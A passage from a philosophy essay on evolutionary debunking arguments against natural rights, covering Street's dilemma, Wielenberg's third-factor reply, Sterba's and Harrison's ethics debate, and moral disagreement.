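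Another suggestion is that moral knowledge is a by-product of abilities that evolved for other purposes. People can do astrophysics, for example, even though understanding it didn't help their ancestors have more children. Street replies that astrophysics extends a more basic ability to learn about physical things, and that realists would have to say what the corresponding moral ability is and how it arose. She thinks this ability would have to be highly specialised and could no more arise by accident than the human eye could. Wielenberg denies her assumption that knowing about rights requires a special faculty.

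### Wielenberg's shared faculties

Wielenberg answered Street in a 2010 article and again in *Robust Ethics*. He rejects step 4, because he thinks evolution could have led people to true beliefs about rights without selecting anyone for grasping the truth. In substance, his argument is this:

1. A being can believe that it has rights only if it has certain sophisticated cognitive faculties, because the idea of a right is hard to understand.
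2. Any being with those faculties has rights in virtue of having them.
3. So any being that believes it has rights is correct.
4. Evolution explains why human beings have these faculties, and the faculties lead them to believe that they have rights.
5. So the faculties cause the belief and also ground the rights, and this is why the two agree.

Philosophers call this a third-factor explanation. Moral Apologetics' *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* illustrates the idea with autumn leaves, which change colour as the weather gets colder, although the cold does not cause the change. The Earth's tilt causes both the colder weather and the loss of light that changes the leaves.

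Wielenberg also suggests how belief in rights might have evolved. As Suikkanen explains, people who think a moral barrier protects them have a motive to resist anyone who crosses it. Others then cross it less often, which makes the people who hold the belief more likely to survive. Pölzler finds this appealing but says it needs more evidence, and that evolutionary psychologists disagree about what that evidence would be. This is not much of a problem for Wielenberg's reply to Street, since Street's account is speculative too. If belief in rights did not evolve, Street's argument does not apply to it, though Field's still does.

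A writer for Moral Apologetics objects that having correct moral beliefs would still be a matter of luck, because the same faculties could have produced different ones. Charles Darwin thought that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. The Evangelical Philosophical Society's *The Contingency Problem* argues that if those women would be mistaken, our correct belief about killing brothers is no more knowledge than a correct reading from a broken clock.

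Wielenberg replies that, for all anyone knows, the laws of nature make it unlikely that intelligent creatures would evolve with very different moral beliefs. He could add that astronomers are not merely lucky to be right about the Earth's orbit, even though people with a different education might have believed that the Sun circles the Earth. But astronomers can point to observations that show the other belief is wrong. It seems we could only cite our own moral judgements against the bee-like women, and they could cite theirs against us.

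### Whether the reply assumes the principle in dispute

Step 2 is Wielenberg's brute principle about rights, so he assumes it. Moral Apologetics' essay on his reply allows this, because his critics say that nobody could know about rights even if rights existed. The natural way to answer them is to suppose that rights exist and show how someone might know about them. But his argument gives someone who doubts step 2 no reason to accept it.

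The medieval lord could make a similar argument. He bases his right to the peasants' labour on noble birth, which also brings an upbringing that teaches people to believe in this right. On his account, noble birth explains both the right and the belief, and why they agree. This shows only that nobles would not be right by sheer luck if the lord's principle were true, and nobody would take that as support for the principle. Wielenberg's argument shows no more than this about his own principle.

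He might answer that we always have to rely on our faculties to explain why they are reliable. Biologists explain the reliability of eyesight by citing cliffs and predators, which they know about through eyesight. But research on vision can also show where eyesight is unreliable, and has found that people are poor at judging colours at the edge of their field of view. By contrast, an explanation that starts from step 2 could never have counted against it.

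How serious this is depends on whether people may trust a moral belief that seems obvious to them until they find a reason to doubt it. If they may, Wielenberg has made real progress by removing one such reason. If they first need an independent check on all their moral beliefs, they will not find one. But nobody has found one for the belief that the future will resemble the past either, and few people think they should give up that belief.

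Suikkanen doubts that people have rights because they have the faculties needed to believe in them, and suggests that the ability to feel or to make plans may give people rights instead. If the ability to feel is enough, believing in one's rights would still go with having them, though less closely, because every creature known to have believed in its rights could also feel. He also asks how the explanation could extend to other moral beliefs, since the ability to think about what is good does not seem to make things good.

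Even for rights, the explanation does not show how anyone could tell which ones people have. It may show that the lord is correct to think he has some, but he has all the faculties on Wielenberg's list, and they helped produce his false belief about the peasants' labour.

### Knowing about other people's rights

The visitor's faculties cause him to believe that the hermit has a right, but the hermit's own faculties ground that right, so something has to connect the two men. Wielenberg makes this connection partly through the advantages of protecting relatives and belonging to a cooperative group, and partly through an evolved habit of treating like cases alike. People who think their own nature gives them rights assume that others share that nature, and conclude that others have rights too.

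This works well for the visitor, who can see that the hermit reasons and plans much as he does. But people can treat like cases alike and still be wrong about which similarities matter. If the members of a tribe think that their ancestry gives them rights, they can deny rights to outsiders without being inconsistent. To show that they are mistaken, Wielenberg has to say that faculties matter and ancestry does not, which takes him back to step 2. His explanation also doesn't account for the belief that a baby has a right not to be hurt, since babies lack the faculties in question.

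Babies can feel pain, though, and many realists think the badness of pain is one truth about value that nobody could miss. Street argues that even the badness of pain depends on attitudes. After certain drugs or operations, some patients report that they feel the same sensation as before but it no longer bothers them. A patient who came to enjoy the sensation would seem to have no reason to stop it.

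Street may be right, but the attitude in question belongs to the person in pain. She allows realists to say that Hitler's depravity depended on what Hitler valued, provided that it did not depend on anyone's view of whether he was depraved. A realist can similarly say that the hermit's pain is bad because he hates it, and that this gives him a right whatever the visitor or society thinks. The realist still has to explain how the visitor could know this. The visitor knows that his own pain is bad for him, but it does not follow that the hermit's pain puts him under a duty.

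### Sterba and Harrison

In *An Ethics without God That Is Compatible with Darwinian Evolution*, Sterba (2024) replies to Street that whatever survives evolution is either adaptive or a by-product of something adaptive. He thinks people can obviously come to know truths, including truths about what they ought to do, because otherwise they could not have a productive discussion. He concludes that this ability must be adaptive or a by-product, so evolution does not threaten it.

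Street would reply that the dispute is about whether people can know independent truths about value. Harrison (2025), in *Why Ethics Requires a God and Is Safer from Evolutionary Debunking Threats*, accepts part of Sterba's answer. Anyone who argues for evolution relies on reasons to *believe* things, so evolution cannot show that no such reasons exist. But a biologist can make the whole case for evolution without assuming that anyone has a moral reason to do anything.

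Sterba also tries to derive morality from the rule that good arguments do not beg the question. Assuming that one's own interests always come first begs the question against altruism, and assuming that other people's always come first begs it against egoism. Sterba concludes that people should compromise by giving priority to the most important interests on either side. The visitor's fun is a minor interest and the hermit's arm is a major one, so on this view the visitor should leave the arm alone.

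Harrison objects that this rule is only about what to believe. People can use it to weigh their own interests against other people's if both already give them reasons to act, but it cannot show that both do. This objection seems correct. Even if Sterba could answer it, he would have shown only what the visitor ought to do, not that the visitor owes it to the hermit.

Harrison's alternative is that all reasons come from a god. His argument is short:

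1. A reason to do or believe something is a relation of favouring, and all such relations come from a single source, which he calls Reason.
2. Only minds can favour anything.
3. So Reason is a mind.

Harrison thinks a mind with so much influence over everyone who reasons deserves to be called a god, although it need not be all-powerful or perfectly good. He adds that it must exist, because anyone who argued against its existence would have to offer reasons. The hermit's pain can still be why Reason opposes the beating, but he says pain cannot itself oppose or favour anything.

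The second premise is doubtful, because "favour" does not always refer to an attitude. Dry soil favours cactuses, and fingerprints can favour the prosecution. Harrison says there is no evidence that the word has a special meaning when people talk about reasons, and that such a meaning would no longer set reasons apart from other facts. But philosophers who say that a fact favours an act usually mean that the fact counts towards doing the act, which seems different from saying that someone approves of it.

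If Harrison is right about reasons, he has a reply to Street. He says that on a view like Sterba's, we can no more infer moral reasons from reasons for belief than unicorns from elephants. But if all reasons express the wishes of one mind, Reason, we can learn something about its character from the reasons we are sure of. Reason wants us to believe what is true, and in a dangerous world true beliefs generally keep people alive. Harrison infers that Reason wishes us well, and so would also want us to look after ourselves and one another.

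This is better than saying that a good God would have given people true moral beliefs, since that relies on a moral belief about what a good being would do. But the inference to Reason's kindness is weak. A farmer may keep his cattle healthy only to sell them, and a mind could care about truth without caring about us.

Another problem with Harrison's view is that it makes it possible for torturing babies for fun to be right, since he accepts that Reason's attitudes could have been different. He thinks that when moral truths seem necessary, Reason is only expressing how strongly she feels, like parents who say "never accept a lift from a stranger". The hermit's right would then last only as long as Reason's attitude did. Elif Nur Balci, who contributed to Sterba's collection, avoids this problem by basing morality on God's inherently good nature. She sides with Sterba against Street but argues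 that a consistent defence of his position ultimately requires God.

Grounding rights in an authority does not necessarily give people a new way to discover them. Sterba asks how anyone could identify God's commands, if not through special revelations to a few people. Harrison answers that we should consult our own reason. So someone who believes in Harrison's god learns of the hermit's right by reasoning, just as an atheist does.

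### Disagreement about rights

Societies disagree about morality, and for much of history many of them accepted slavery. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong*, J. L. Mackie also argued that differences in how people live explain such disagreement better than differences in how well they perceive moral facts. He thought people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, for example, and not the other way round.

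Some disagreements about rights come from disagreements about facts. Villagers who burned a woman as a witch may have agreed with us that killing innocent people is wrong, but wrongly thought she had murdered a child by magic. In other cases people had a motive to be mistaken, as slaveholders did. But people who agree on the facts and have nothing to gain still disagree about animal rights and property rights, so these explanations do not account for every disagreement.

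The disagreement may also be shallower than it looks. Mahlmann (2023), in *The Mentalist Theory of Ethics and Law*, describes principles of moral cognition behind people's judgements about justice, care for others and respect for human beings, and supports his account with research on young children. Opinion on slavery has converged. But Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, offers a debunking explanation of moral progress. If a norm spread mainly because it made the countries that adopted it more powerful, for instance, its spread would not be evidence that it is correct.

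Critics of natural rights have an explanation for every pattern of belief. Street attributes shared beliefs to evolution, Mackie attributes differing ones to ways of life, and Valentini attributes the belief in natural rights to growing up among norms that create rights. But if agreement and disagreement both count against natural rights, neither matters much to the objection. The objection is that none of these explanations includes any facts about rights, which is Field's problem again.

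Disagreement adds to that problem. Many people who accepted slavery had the faculties Wielenberg describes, and they were wrong about whose rights counted. So even if people can be trusted about whether they themselves have rights, they have often been poor judges of other people's. That is a good reason to be less confident about disputed rights, such as property rights, than about the hermit's right not to be beaten for fun.

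### Whether other accounts have an easier answer

If social recognition creates rights, people can discover rights by observation. An anthropologist could watch how members of a society treat one another and what they enforce, and on Darby's view she would then know what rights they have. Evolution does not threaten this kind of knowledge. Kahane (2011) points out in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* that debunking arguments presuppose that moral truths are objective. If people's attitudes make moral claims true, then evolution influenced the truths by influencing the attitudes. *Ethical Norms Are Based on Consensus, and Ethics Compatible with Darwinian Evolution* (2025), a response to Harrison, bases ethical norms on consensus, which people can also observe.

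Valentini gains less from this, because she thinks a norm creates a right only if it is compatible with natural duties, and people still need some way to know about those duties. Darby has no such difficulty with particular rights, but the anthropologist could not observe whether only recognition creates them, as he claims. She would see the same things in a society where slaves had rights that nobody recognised. A theory is also no more likely to be true because it makes rights easy to know about. People's ages would be easy to know if everyone were the age listed in their passport, but passports can be wrong.

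Moral naturalists are in between. Anyone can know that a broken arm hurts the hermit and interferes with his plans, but naturalists also have to know that facts like these amount to a right or ground one. Street argues that they can learn this only by relying on their moral judgements, so her dilemma applies to them too. Naturalists escape it if they hold that people's attitudes determine which natural facts matter, as Peter Railton does in his account of what is good for a person. But if rights depended on attitudes in this way, a large enough change in people's attitudes would abolish the hermit's right.

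Street concludes only that truths about value depend on attitudes, not that nobody has rights. On one such view she describes, a person has a reason to do something if he would judge that he does after bringing all his value judgements into balance with one another. The visitor could then be mistaken about the hermit, because he might have reasons to leave the hermit alone that he has not noticed. But if the visitor's values were cruel and fitted together perfectly, he would have no such reason, and there would be nothing about the hermit's right for him to discover.
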